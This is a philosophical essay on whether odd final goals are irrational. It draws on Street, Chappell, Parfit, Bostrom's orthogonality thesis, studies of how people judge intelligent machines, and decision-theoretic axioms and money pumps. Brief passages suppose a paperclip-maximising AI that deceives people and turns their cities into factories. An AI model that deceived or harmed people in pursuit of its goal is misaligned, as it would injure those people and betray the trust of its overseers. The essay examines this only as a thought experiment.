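*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out Street's argument about belief in detail, starting by separating the claim that a fact makes something more likely from the claim that the fact is therefore a reason to believe it. Street imagines Ben, who knows that the moon has no water or habitable environment and agrees that this makes intelligent life there unlikely. He says there is intelligent life there anyway, because he counts only what is amusing as a reason for or against believing it. Street thinks that Ben doesn't really believe what he says, because she holds that part of believing something is treating whatever one thinks bears on its truth as a reason for or against it. If so, nobody who has beliefs can go badly wrong about whether such considerations are reasons, and she concludes that whether they are reasons depends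 on the attitudes that make someone a believer.

The same work raises a good objection. Perhaps Ben doesn't believe that there is life on the moon, but he could still have a genuine belief about reasons. Suppose he seriously considers the arguments for and against the claim that likelihood gives people reasons to believe things, and decides that the claim is false. He is then treating what bears on the truth of *that* claim as reasons, so he counts as believing that it is false. So someone can be mistaken about it, even if Street is right about what belief involves.

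Street's worry about realism is that evolution would have led people to any independent truths about what is worth wanting only by luck. She extends this worry to reasons for belief, as an argument against anyone who rejects her account of belief. A realist might answer that evolution favoured people who could recognise such truths, but Street thinks it is simpler to say that certain habits of judgement helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce. She opens her paper with W. V. Quine's remark that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before reproducing. *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) concludes that neither of her arguments does realists much harm.

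Quine's remark seems to support starting beliefs more than final goals. People's ancestors survived partly because they expected tigers to go on eating meat and the tigers did, so the explanation of why people have this expectation includes the fact that makes it correct. An aversion to injury would have helped them survive whether or not pain is bad. But the explanation covers only expectations that have already come true, so the counterinductive person can accept the history of evolution and take it as a sign that induction is about to fail.

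If Street is right, people with sufficiently unusual attitudes have different reasons for belief from everyone else. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo describes Shannon, who believes whatever her other beliefs make likely unless the conclusion would leave her severely depressed. Unlike Ben, she plainly has beliefs. On Street's view, she may have no reason to accept a depressing conclusion, however likely it is. Guardo also thinks someone could be a perfectly good believer without having any reason to prefer simple scientific theories to complicated ones.

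Many people will feel that Shannon, like the counterinductive person, is making a mistake. Street can reply that these people are judging both by standards they happen to share. In *Why are Epistemic Reasons Normative?*, Callahan (2023) prefers a hybrid of the view that the authority of reasons for belief depends on a person's stance and the view that it doesn't. Such a position might allow that Shannon has her own reasons for avoiding the conclusion while still treating the conclusion's likelihood as a reason to believe it.

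Guardo points out that Street's view limits what her own argument can achieve. Her argument from evolution relies on two standards, that people should believe what their other beliefs make likely and that they should prefer simpler scientific explanations. On her view, someone who shares neither standard has no reason to be convinced. Guardo doesn't think this is a serious problem, because the realists Street wants to convince share these standards. That seems a fair defence, but a philosopher who thinks that all starting beliefs are equally free still can't say that everyone ought to agree with him. Chappell observes that critics of moral realism who say realists should give up their view, whatever the realists' own starting points imply, are relying on the kind of independent standard that the critics themselves reject.

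## Whether the strangeness of a goal is evidence that it is irrational

Philosophers who call a goal irrational often rely on little more than an example and the reader's reaction to it. They expect readers to see that something is wrong with the man who has future-Tuesday indifference, or the machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. Such a reaction counts for little by itself against a belief. It sounds bizarre that the ground is moving round the sun at about thirty kilometres a second, but people accept it because the evidence is good. There is no agreed way to check a final goal against evidence, so the argument that a goal is irrational depends more on the reaction.

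### Three men who do not care about Tuesdays

Sharon Street thinks the impression that strange goals are irrational is unreliable. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) is about what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, imaginary people whose values are very odd but perfectly consistent. In her view, they seem irrational because readers imagine them in too little detail, and a fuller story makes them intelligible.

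Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), starts from Street's distinction between two versions of the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is content to have an agonising operation the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets arranging it. His earlier self might pay someone to make sure he turns up, and his Tuesday self might try to climb out of the window, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. Readers who recoil from this may be objecting morally to what he does to his Tuesday self against that self's will, which is not obviously an objection to his reasoning. Parfit's description is closer to this version, since his man cares about pain in the normal way once Tuesday comes.

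Street's other man, Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain at all times, including on Tuesday. Some peculiar evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle in which he becomes detached from pain on Tuesdays, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He has the sensation but stays calm, so he doesn't really suffer. He therefore books painful treatment for Tuesdays and has no regrets afterwards, which seems quite sensible.

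Chappell objects that Indy is no longer an example of the attitude in question. Indy's detachment doesn't depend on what day he thinks it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding his pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. The man Parfit's critics need to defend has the same psychology all week, and discounts a pain just because it falls on a Tuesday. If he mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, that day's pain would be as agonising for him as any other.

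Chappell distinguishes the two men by offering them a choice. Scientists will either make the man suffer intensely on Tuesday, after brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday, or make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. Anyone who is indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and just happened to suffer very little on them. If he chooses the intense suffering, his detachment no longer explains his choice, because he won't be detached while he believes it is Wednesday.

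This seems to be a good reply, and it also suggests why Indy's story worked. The story made Tuesday's pain different from Wednesday's in a way that matters. A story about a man who thinks that pain on Tuesdays earns him forgiveness would work for a similar reason. Parfit ruled out all such differences, and without them it is hard to see what could attract the man to his choice. Chappell had already called the preference ad hoc in *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007). So people who find the man irrational may be responding to his lack of a reason, and not merely to his being unusual. One reader of Chappell's reply agreed with his verdict on the purer version, but added that he was still filling in details that the story left open. This worry is fair, but it applies equally to people who find an eccentric perfectly reasonable.

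Some stories explain an odd indifference without making one pain different from another. *The Politics of the Self* describes creatures called Anchorites, who never interact and so don't need shared values. It then imagines creatures whose lives divide into very brief units, each indifferent to the others. People can perhaps understand how such creatures might come to lack concern for their own futures. But people can understand how someone came to have an attitude without finding it reasonable. A man's friends may understand his fear of spiders once they hear about his childhood, even though the spiders are harmless. Street needs her stories to do more than explain where the eccentric's values came from.

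### Caligula

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, describes the most disturbing of the eccentrics, an ideally coherent Caligula who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. Critics use this example against constructivism, the view that truths about a person's reasons consist in what follows from that person's own judgements about reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that Caligula seems to have a reason to torture people on Street's version of this view. Constructivism also seems to give some people too few reasons, because someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child, even when he would lose nothing by it, may not have one on this view.

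A fuller story makes Caligula seem worse. Cruelty is a familiar human motive, so people already understand him fairly well, and more detail makes them picture him more vividly. A reader's comment on exapologist's blog post about Street's work, *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), reports that Street responds to the case by separating moral reasons from reasons overall. On this view, people may be right that Caligula acts immorally but wrong to infer that he has most reason to stop. The commenter suspects that this commits Street to an unexpected combination, in which truths about right and wrong don't depend on anyone's attitudes but truths about reasons do. The commenter isn't sure that this is a problem.

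Whether or not the distinction weakens Street's argument, it helps in interpreting reactions to the examples. Caligula is horrifying but not very strange, while the man with future-Tuesday indifference is strange but harms nobody else. The paperclip maximiser is both strange and dangerous, so someone who recoils from it may not know which feature is responsible. If the machine instead turned barren rock into paperclips in a lifeless solar system that nobody would ever visit, much of the urge to condemn it would disappear. It would still seem pointless, as Rawls's man who counts blades of grass does to many people. This milder reaction is a better guide to whether the goal is irrational apart from the damage it does.

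Street can also explain why people are usually right to be suspicious of odd goals. In one of her examples, a woman with a nut allergy judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili, which contains nuts, and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. Street thinks the judgement about her life wins because it is much more deeply hers, with many of her other judgements supporting it. The same reasoning applies to a man who claims to live for paperclips but also wants company and rest, so his neighbours are right to call him irrational. On Street's view, they would be wrong only if they said the same of an eccentric whose judgements were coherent, and nobody has met such a person.

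Parfit was suspicious of philosophers who explain away a reaction that they share. Schroeder had admitted that some apparent counterexamples to his view were intuitively powerful, and had then tried to explain that power away. Parfit took this as a sign that Schroeder did not really accept his own view. Schroeder complains about this in *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, and his complaint seems justified. Someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion can believe that they are equal while admitting that one still looks longer. But measuring the lines gave him a reason to distrust how they look, and a philosopher who explains away a reaction to an eccentric needs some other reason to think that the reaction misleads people.

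### What human psychology contributes

Bostrom offers a possible reason to doubt that a goal's strangeness is evidence of irrationality. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had enormously different personalities, but people judge this by comparison with other human beings. Among all possible minds, the two are very similar. Bostrom also borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman herself and probably never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. Someone who thinks that paperclips are obviously not worth wanting may likewise be mistaking a fact about human beings for a fact about paperclips.

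Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate it with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief might still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any justification for it. If Street is right about evolution, people's sense of what is worth wanting lacks justification in the same way. The argument would then remove one ground for calling the paperclip maximiser's goal unreasonable, but it would not show that the goal is reasonable, just as learning about the pill does not show that baobabs come from somewhere else.

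Bostrom's remarks give people a good reason not to expect a machine to want food, friends or a reputation, and not to be surprised by one that doesn't. Finding a goal pointless is different from finding it surprising, and the remarks are less effective against it. Many people spend hours on slot machines, and an observer can find this pointless without being surprised. Very few people have devoted years to deciphering a dead language, but hardly anyone thinks they were foolish to want to read it. Someone who is used to the idea of alien minds may still see nothing in a paperclip that would make it worth wanting for its own sake.

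A more ambitious debunker will say that evolution also produced our sense that some things are pointless. This argument threatens many other beliefs, and Dale and Saad note that some philosophers reject evolutionary debunking for that reason. One such belief seems to be that counterinduction is absurd. Humans learn by expecting patterns to continue, so they would find it ridiculous to expect the sun not to rise, whether or not it was going to rise.

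As Chappell observed, nobody can defend induction without relying on it. Dale and Saad describe a similar difficulty about values. If a debunking argument covers every value judgement, nobody can answer it by choosing a better standard for values, because that choice also relies on a value judgement. A debunker who forbids people to defend their values by appealing to those values should either forbid them to defend induction by appealing to its record or explain why the conviction that agony is bad can't help to support itself.

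The two cases still differ, because observation can show that people's feelings about patterns are wrong. Many gamblers who have seen a roulette wheel come up red five times feel that black is due, which is a minor case of counterinduction. Records of past spins show that black is no more likely than before, so a gambler who studies them has a reason to distrust the feeling. But a feeling about what is worth wanting can conflict only with other judgements about value. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* gives examples of such conflicts, including people who reasoned their way out of moral objections that rested on disgust. These changes may be real improvements, but no later observation showed that people were right to give up the disgust rather than the principle it conflicted with. The debunking argument therefore seems to weaken intuitions about goals more than intuitions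 about induction, at least for anyone who already trusts induction.

Debunking arguments also threaten some intuitions about goals more than others. Dale and Saad suggest that when an argument threatens a very large part of what people believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up the beliefs. This reasoning can protect the conviction that agony is bad, because so many other judgements depend on it, but not the feeling that paperclips are pointless, which a person could give up with little effect on their other beliefs. Some debunking arguments also apply only to certain values. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial benevolence. If they are right, a critic of the paperclip maximiser should focus more on the people it harms than on how odd it is.

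Bentham's Bulldog expects machines to be alien in many ways, and denies that he is treating them as human. He argues that evolution gave people general powers of reasoning, which they used to discover that future-Tuesday indifference is irrational, and that a machine might well do the same. This is a reasonable answer where someone can state the reasoning, as Chappell does when he says that the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays fails to treat like cases alike. It is much weaker for the goal of making paperclips, where the critic can often report only a feeling that the goal is pointless.

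A reader of his essay compares basic values with the axioms of geometry. Mathematicians found consistent geometries in which two lines parallel to a third need not be parallel to each other, although for centuries it had seemed self-evident that they must be. The comparison is a good reason to be wary of self-evidence. It doesn't show that every set of basic values is equally correct, because even when several geometries are consistent, there can still be a fact about which one describes physical space. Physicists can investigate that by measuring, but nobody knows how to measure whether happiness is worth more than paperclips.

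exapologist prefers a view on which reasons depend on the species. Natural selection has given human beings certain basic judgements about value, and their reasons follow from these. If someone asks why human beings start from these judgements and not others, the answer is that this is how they are made. On this view, the strangeness of a goal is fairly good evidence that a human being would be unreasonable to have it, and no evidence at all about a machine.

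### How easy it is to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis rely on intuitions too. Bostrom writes that "one can easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence that cares only about paperclips or grains of sand. If readers shouldn't trust their reactions to an eccentric they have imagined in little detail, they should also be careful with their intuitions about a superintelligence described in a single sentence.

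Bentham's Bulldog replies that people can just as easily imagine a being that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it denies. Yet they would still expect a vastly intelligent machine to work out that evolution happened. He is right that being able to imagine a combination is weak evidence of how likely it is. But Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, and a brilliant denier of evolution may be possible too. One reader of the essay calls the thesis obviously true if it is about what someone could build in principle, and obviously false if it means that all combinations are equally easy to build. None of this settles whether the maximiser's goal is irrational.

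The two cases differ once someone fills in the details. A machine that denies evolution must still predict how quickly bacteria will become resistant to a new drug, and which rocks are likely to contain a certain fossil. If it gets these things wrong, it is not a brilliant biologist. If it gets them right by calculating exactly as though evolution had happened, it is hard to say in what sense it denies evolution. The paperclip maximiser doesn't raise this problem, because its goal makes no predictions.

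Other details make the maximiser harder to picture. Bentham's Bulldog quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that the machine would have to understand human moral philosophy better than any human does in order to deceive people, yet would never use this knowledge to question its own goal. Aaronson says, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." It seems odd that the machine could follow every argument against making paperclips, know which ones people found convincing, and remain unmoved, partly because a person who understood a good argument that well would usually be at least somewhat moved by it. Whether a machine would be depends on how its understanding connects with its motives, which we can't discover by trying harder to picture it.

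### What people expect of intelligent machines

Most of these intuitions come from philosophers and people who write about AI. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett studied the related question of whether people who are told that an agent is intelligent infer that it is moral. They ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants.

In one study, 695 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high, and others that experts had rated it as very low. Participants then rated how moral they expected the agent to be on a seven-point scale, and rated the intelligent agents higher. They may only have expected a clever agent to know more about right and wrong, so Myers and Everett ran further studies that separated moral competence, such as understanding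 moral norms, from moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm and help others. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

People still expected more intelligent agents to have better motives. In a study of 353 people, the description of the agent's intelligence accounted for about 50 per cent of the variation in ratings of moral competence and 16 per cent of the variation in ratings of moral motivation, after allowing for the other factors. Another 362 people rated an unintelligent agent, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. Ratings of moral motivation rose for both OmegaAI and Tom, but nearly twice as much for OmegaAI (effect sizes of 1.07 and 0.56). In the last study, 365 people said directly how they thought such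 a breakthrough would change the agent. They expected its motives to improve, though less than its moral understanding, and expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

These results suggest that many people don't find it natural to separate intelligence from good motives. They do not show that people think a strange goal is irrational, because participants were not asked about that. Participants also did not know what OmegaAI was trying to achieve. They may have pictured a commercial assistant trained to be helpful, and expected a more intelligent one to be more helpful. Someone who answered this way could still easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. Myers and Everett attribute the good behaviour of capable AI systems largely to deliberate safety training, and accept that public opinion does not determine whether the orthogonality thesis is true.

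The studies also found that people infer intelligence from morality, which bears more closely on strange goals. People who read that an agent had very low morality rated it as less intelligent, especially when the agent was Tom. This may be partly because Myers and Everett defined morality in this study partly as an ability to make good decisions. But they also cite an earlier finding by Stellar and Willer that people judged those who had acted immorally to be less competent, even while saying that moral character should be irrelevant to how well someone does a job. Someone who is sure that a paperclip maximiser must be reasoning badly could be making the same mistake, and should check whether he can find the bad reasoning.

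## What theories of rational choice require of goals

Decision theory sets exact conditions on how a person's preferences should fit together, so it can help someone check whether a strange goal involves bad reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard version as a minimal account of rationality. It concentrates on how to choose when one is unsure what will happen, and leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

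### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) considered preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem rests on four axioms:

1. *Completeness*: given any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
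3. *Continuity*: if she ranks B between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
4. *Independence*: if she likes B at least as much as A, she likes a chance of B at least as much as an equal chance of A, provided the two lotteries are otherwise the same.

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, in the sense that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, whether or not she calculates it.

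Suppose a woman likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, we can give Amsterdam a utility of 0, Cardiff 1 and Bangkok 3/4. Utilities of 1, 5 and 4 would work equally well, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. The numbers represent how she ranks lotteries, not how happy each holiday would make her. Someone who thinks the three cities range from terrible to wonderful could have the same utilities as someone who thinks they range from bad to quite bad.

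People do violate the axioms. In a puzzle devised by Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. When the other tickets pay nothing, though, they prefer having 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to having 34 that pay $2,400. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 is greater than 0.33 times the utility of $2,500. The second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Either preference alone would be acceptable, and some philosophers think the pair is too.

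### A man who never minds Tuesday's pain

Because the theorem works in both directions, we can show that someone satisfies the axioms by giving him a utility function and supposing that he maximises its expected value. Consider a man who, like Street's Indy, is always indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, including on Tuesday itself. Let his utility be minus the number of units of pain he feels on other days. 100 units on Tuesday have a utility of 0, and 1 unit on Wednesday has a utility of -1. He would accept the 100 units on Tuesday to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of the 1 unit on Wednesday, which has an expected utility of -0.001. His preferences are still complete, transitive, continuous and independent in the required sense.

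The paperclip maximiser also satisfies the four axioms if its utility is the number of paperclips. A machine that wanted as few paperclips as possible would satisfy them with minus that number. Even someone indifferent between all outcomes satisfies them, because we can give every outcome a utility of 0. Leonard Savage's later theory excludes such a person, because Savage wanted to work out people's beliefs from their preferences and couldn't do that for someone who never preferred one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this exclusion is not a requirement of rationality.

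### Paying twice for the same operation

Parfit's original man is easier to exploit, because he cares about Tuesday's pain in the normal way once Tuesday comes. Suppose his preferences change at midnight, and on Monday he is booked for a Wednesday operation that will cause him 1 unit of pain. The clinic offers to replace it with one on Tuesday evening that will cause him 100 units. On Monday he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, so he pays £10 for the change. On Tuesday morning he is horrified by the prospect and pays another £10 to change back. He has lost £20 and has the booking he started with, and he can lose the same amount every week if he needs weekly operations.

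Yet his preferences on Monday satisfy all four axioms, and so do his different preferences on Tuesday. A couple with a shared bank account could lose money in a similar way, without either of them wanting anything unreasonable, if one kept paying to turn the heating up and the other kept paying to turn it down. The man loses money because his goals change, and he could prevent this either by caring about Tuesday's pain all week or by never caring about it.

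He may not need to change his goals. If he foresees on Monday that he will change the booking back, he knows that the first payment will only cost him money, so he can refuse to make it. Or he could make his Tuesday booking impossible to cancel, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he foresaw that he would want to stay with the sirens once he heard them. The man would then lose only the first £10, but he would suffer the 100 units. If the problem with him were that he could be exploited, this precaution would be an improvement.

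Unstable beliefs also make people exploitable. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.2 that it will rain on Wednesday, and he knows that this credence will jump to 0.8 on Tuesday for no good reason. On Monday he will accept 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and on Tuesday he will pay 70p to buy it back, losing 40p whatever the weather. He violates the Reflection principle, which requires people to have the credences now that they expect to have later. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, compares a series of trades with a series of bets against someone who violates Reflection. The principle has exceptions, since a person who expects to be drunk tonight shouldn't adopt tonight's opinions this morning. So exploitation shows that a person's attitudes at two times conflict, but not which of them is mistaken.

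Foresight helps less when someone's preferences form a circle at a single time. John Broome's traveller Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. A naive Maurice would pay to switch from home to mountaineering, then to Rome, then back to home. He might avoid this by looking ahead, but *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) argues that people with such preferences can be exploited even if they look ahead.

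In a pump of this kind, a travel agent might first offer to let Maurice stay at home for £10. If he declines, he can have a free trip to Rome. If he declines that too, he must choose between a free mountaineering trip and staying at home for nothing. Maurice reasons backwards from this last choice, where he would pick the mountains. The second choice is therefore in effect between Rome and the mountains, and he would take Rome. That makes his first choice one between paying £10 to stay at home and going to Rome. If he would give up more than £10 to stay at home rather than go to Rome, he pays, even though he could have stayed at home for nothing by declining both offers and then choosing home.

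In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson claims to find compelling arguments of this general kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. If these arguments succeed, they show that some combinations of preferences are irrational. But they do not count against Indy or the paperclip maximiser, whose preferences satisfy all four axioms and do not change.

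### Maurice's reasons

Maurice can explain his preferences. Cities bore him, so he would rather stay at home than see Rome, and mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather see Rome than climb. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would make him feel like a coward, whereas turning them down for Rome would seem cultured. This seems reasonable, so staying at home after turning down Rome is apparently a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. If they are two outcomes, his preferences no longer form a circle. He ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as home without cowardice, Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice.

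The travel agent has not exploited Maurice either. Staying at home for free would have been cowardly, so he has paid £10 for something he likes better. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, therefore thinks that money pumps can't settle the matter unless we have already decided that an outcome stays the same whatever the alternatives were.

Broome discusses the case in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), which distinguishes two kinds of Humean. Extreme Humeans think that no preferences are irrational, even in combination. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational, but think that people should take the means to their ends and satisfy axioms such as transitivity. Broome worries that anyone can use Maurice's defence. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can count "A when I could have had B" and "A when I could have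 had C" as different outcomes, which gives him a consistent ranking of four outcomes. If people can always do this, transitivity rules out no preferences, and the moderate view becomes the extreme one.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes two ways Broome would prevent this. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes whose differences could not justify a preference. Both imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean denies.

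Broome's rule could make Indy's preferences about Tuesday's pain inconsistent. Suppose the day of the week can't justify a preference, so that 100 units of pain on Tuesday and 100 units on Wednesday count as the same outcome. Indy prefers 100 units on Tuesday to 1 unit on Wednesday, but prefers 1 unit on Wednesday to 100 units on Wednesday. His preferences between the same two outcomes then contradict each other. Without the rule, he satisfies every axiom. Whether he is irrational by the standards of decision theory therefore depends on whether a difference of day can justify a preference, which is what Parfit and his critics disagreed about.

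A person with incoherent credences is less able to defend them by redescribing what they are about. If he gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, he can't say he had a different rain in mind each time, because whether it will rain doesn't depend on which question he is considering. Maurice, by contrast, really would be in a different situation if he had turned down the mountains. A question like Broome's does arise for starting beliefs, where people have to decide whether green emeralds or grue ones are alike.

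James Dreier (1996) tried to save the moderate Humean without judging Maurice's preferences by an outside standard. He argued that Maurice must be able to compare all four outcomes, including pairs he could never choose between. Since Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, he must also prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. He can't face that choice, because turning down the mountains would make him a coward, but he can imagine it. If he imagines having no reason to feel cowardly and would still rather climb than stay at home, his preferences are inconsistent. Transitivity therefore rules out some preferences, however finely Maurice describes the outcomes.

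Filipović replies that Dreier's test is too easy to pass. His example is Herb, who wants only to earn as much as possible from his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, and explains that he hates the idea of investing in Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. He may have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier requires, but his preferences still seem circular.

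A Humean can answer that it matters whether Herb's explanation is true. If Herb cares only about returns, whether Volkswagen was on offer makes no difference to anything he wants, so his preferences are inconsistent. If he really hates owning Fiat shares in those circumstances, he has an odd final preference as well as a desire for money, and Humeans already tolerate odd final preferences. Mamou similarly holds that decision theorists have to start from a description that includes everything the person cares about, and that their theory does not supply it. He illustrates this with an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the certain outcome is described as 400 people dying, most prefer the gamble. To call them inconsistent, we have to assume that they see no important difference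 between being saved and not dying.

This seems enough to keep moderate Humeanism from collapsing, but the axioms then constrain preferences much less on their own, because we can't tell whether someone has violated them unless we already know what he cares about.

### Why choices do not separate beliefs from goals

Economists have traditionally tried to infer people's beliefs and desires from their choices. Suppose Carol would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails. This suggests that she thinks heads is more likely, but only if the prize would be worth the same to her either way. Dan might make the same choice because he values the prize more if the coin lands heads.

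In the table, Carol has a credence of 0.9 that the coin will land heads, and she values a prize the same whether it lands heads or tails. Dan's credence in heads is 0.5, but he values every prize 1.8 times as much as Carol does if the coin lands heads, and 0.2 times as much if it lands tails.

| | Weight on a prize if heads | Weight on a prize if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
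| Dan | 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

If a ticket pays a prize worth *x* to Carol on heads and a prize worth *y* to her on tails, its expected utility is 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* for both of them. They will therefore make the same choice between any two tickets.

New evidence won't make their choices differ either. Suppose the coin has landed out of sight, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that it landed tails. Carol's credence in heads falls to about 0.69 and Dan's to 0.2. Carol now weights prizes on heads by about 0.69 and prizes on tails by about 0.31. Dan weights them by 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Both pairs of weights are in the ratio 9 to 4, so Carol and Dan still agree about every ticket.

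Savage's theory excludes Dan by requiring that an outcome have the same value whatever else is true. If someone likes lemonade more on hot days, "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" have to be separate outcomes. But Savage also needs people to have preferences about every way of assigning outcomes to circumstances, including an option that provides lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids these impossible options, but the same preferences can then fit several sets of credences, which may even disagree about which of two things is more likely. James Joyce thinks this is right, since we shouldn't expect preferences alone to reveal exactly what someone believes.

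People with different beliefs and goals can make the same choices. A man who bets heavily that the moon is made of cheese might have a credence of 0.9 that it is. Or he might have a credence of only 0.01, but value money 90 times as much if the moon is cheese and about a tenth as much if it isn't. Similarly, someone who is certain that nobody can feel pain on a Tuesday will book the same operations as someone who doesn't care about Tuesday's pain. Most people would call the certainty irrational, while philosophers disagree about the indifference. The distinction between beliefs and goals can still support different standards, because people who make the same choices can differ in what they expect. If a Tuesday operation hurts, the person who was certain it wouldn't will be astonished, and the person who didn't care about the pain will not.

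### Interpreting people charitably

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour, but both Carol's and Dan's attitudes would satisfy this principle. Lewis also proposed a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should suppose, as far as possible, that Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has had.

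If the person choosing between tickets has seen the coin land heads 90 times in 100 tosses, a charitable interpreter will tend to attribute Carol's attitudes to them. If the coin looks ordinary, and the prize is a seat at a match that the person's team will probably play in only if it calls heads and wins the toss, the interpreter will tend to attribute Dan's. The interpreter uses the person's evidence to judge what they probably believe, and their circumstances to judge what they probably value.

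In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis applied the principle of charity to both starting beliefs and basic desires. On his view, interpreters should assume that people expect emeralds to be green, not grue. They should also assume that people want a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and otherwise a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Wanting the latter is about as arbitrary as future-Tuesday indifference.

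An interpreter can drop the assumption when the rest of someone's behaviour is evidence against it. For example, it may be more charitable to interpret the paperclip maximiser as having a strange goal than a kind one. An interpreter could suppose that it wants people to be happy and thinks paperclips make them happy. But the machine also accurately predicts how people will resist when it turns their cities into factories, so the interpreter would have to attribute to it a bizarre belief that it never applies to anything else.

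Philosophers can read Lewis's principle of charity in two ways. A Humean may treat it as a generalisation about human beings, who mostly want food, company and long lives. A critic of Hume may take literally Lewis's talk of what Karl, the person being interpreted, *ought* to desire, and argue that we already rely on standards for goals whenever we work out what someone wants. Neither reading gives a reason to treat starting beliefs and final goals differently, since Lewis's presumptions cover both.

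### Changing a belief and changing a goal

When the witness spoke, Carol and Dan both changed their credences by conditionalisation, the usual Bayesian rule, but neither changed how much they valued the prizes. Decision theorists have no corresponding rule for when Dan should value prizes less if the coin lands heads.

Evidence changes how much people value things as means. Suppose a mountaineer assigns a utility of 10 to climbing a peak in good weather, -20 to being caught there in a storm, and 0 to staying in the valley. If her credence in good weather is 0.6, an attempt has an expected utility of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × -20) = -2, so she should stay in the valley. A free and perfectly reliable forecast would let her climb only in good weather, which raises her expected utility to (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who maximise expected utility should always be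 willing to look at free evidence before choosing. The mountaineer's calculations take her utilities for the summit and the storm as given.

Conditionalisation likewise takes a person's prior as given. But even the man with the cheese prior could observe something that would lower his credence by his own standards, whereas no observation will make the paperclip maximiser value paperclips less for their own sake.

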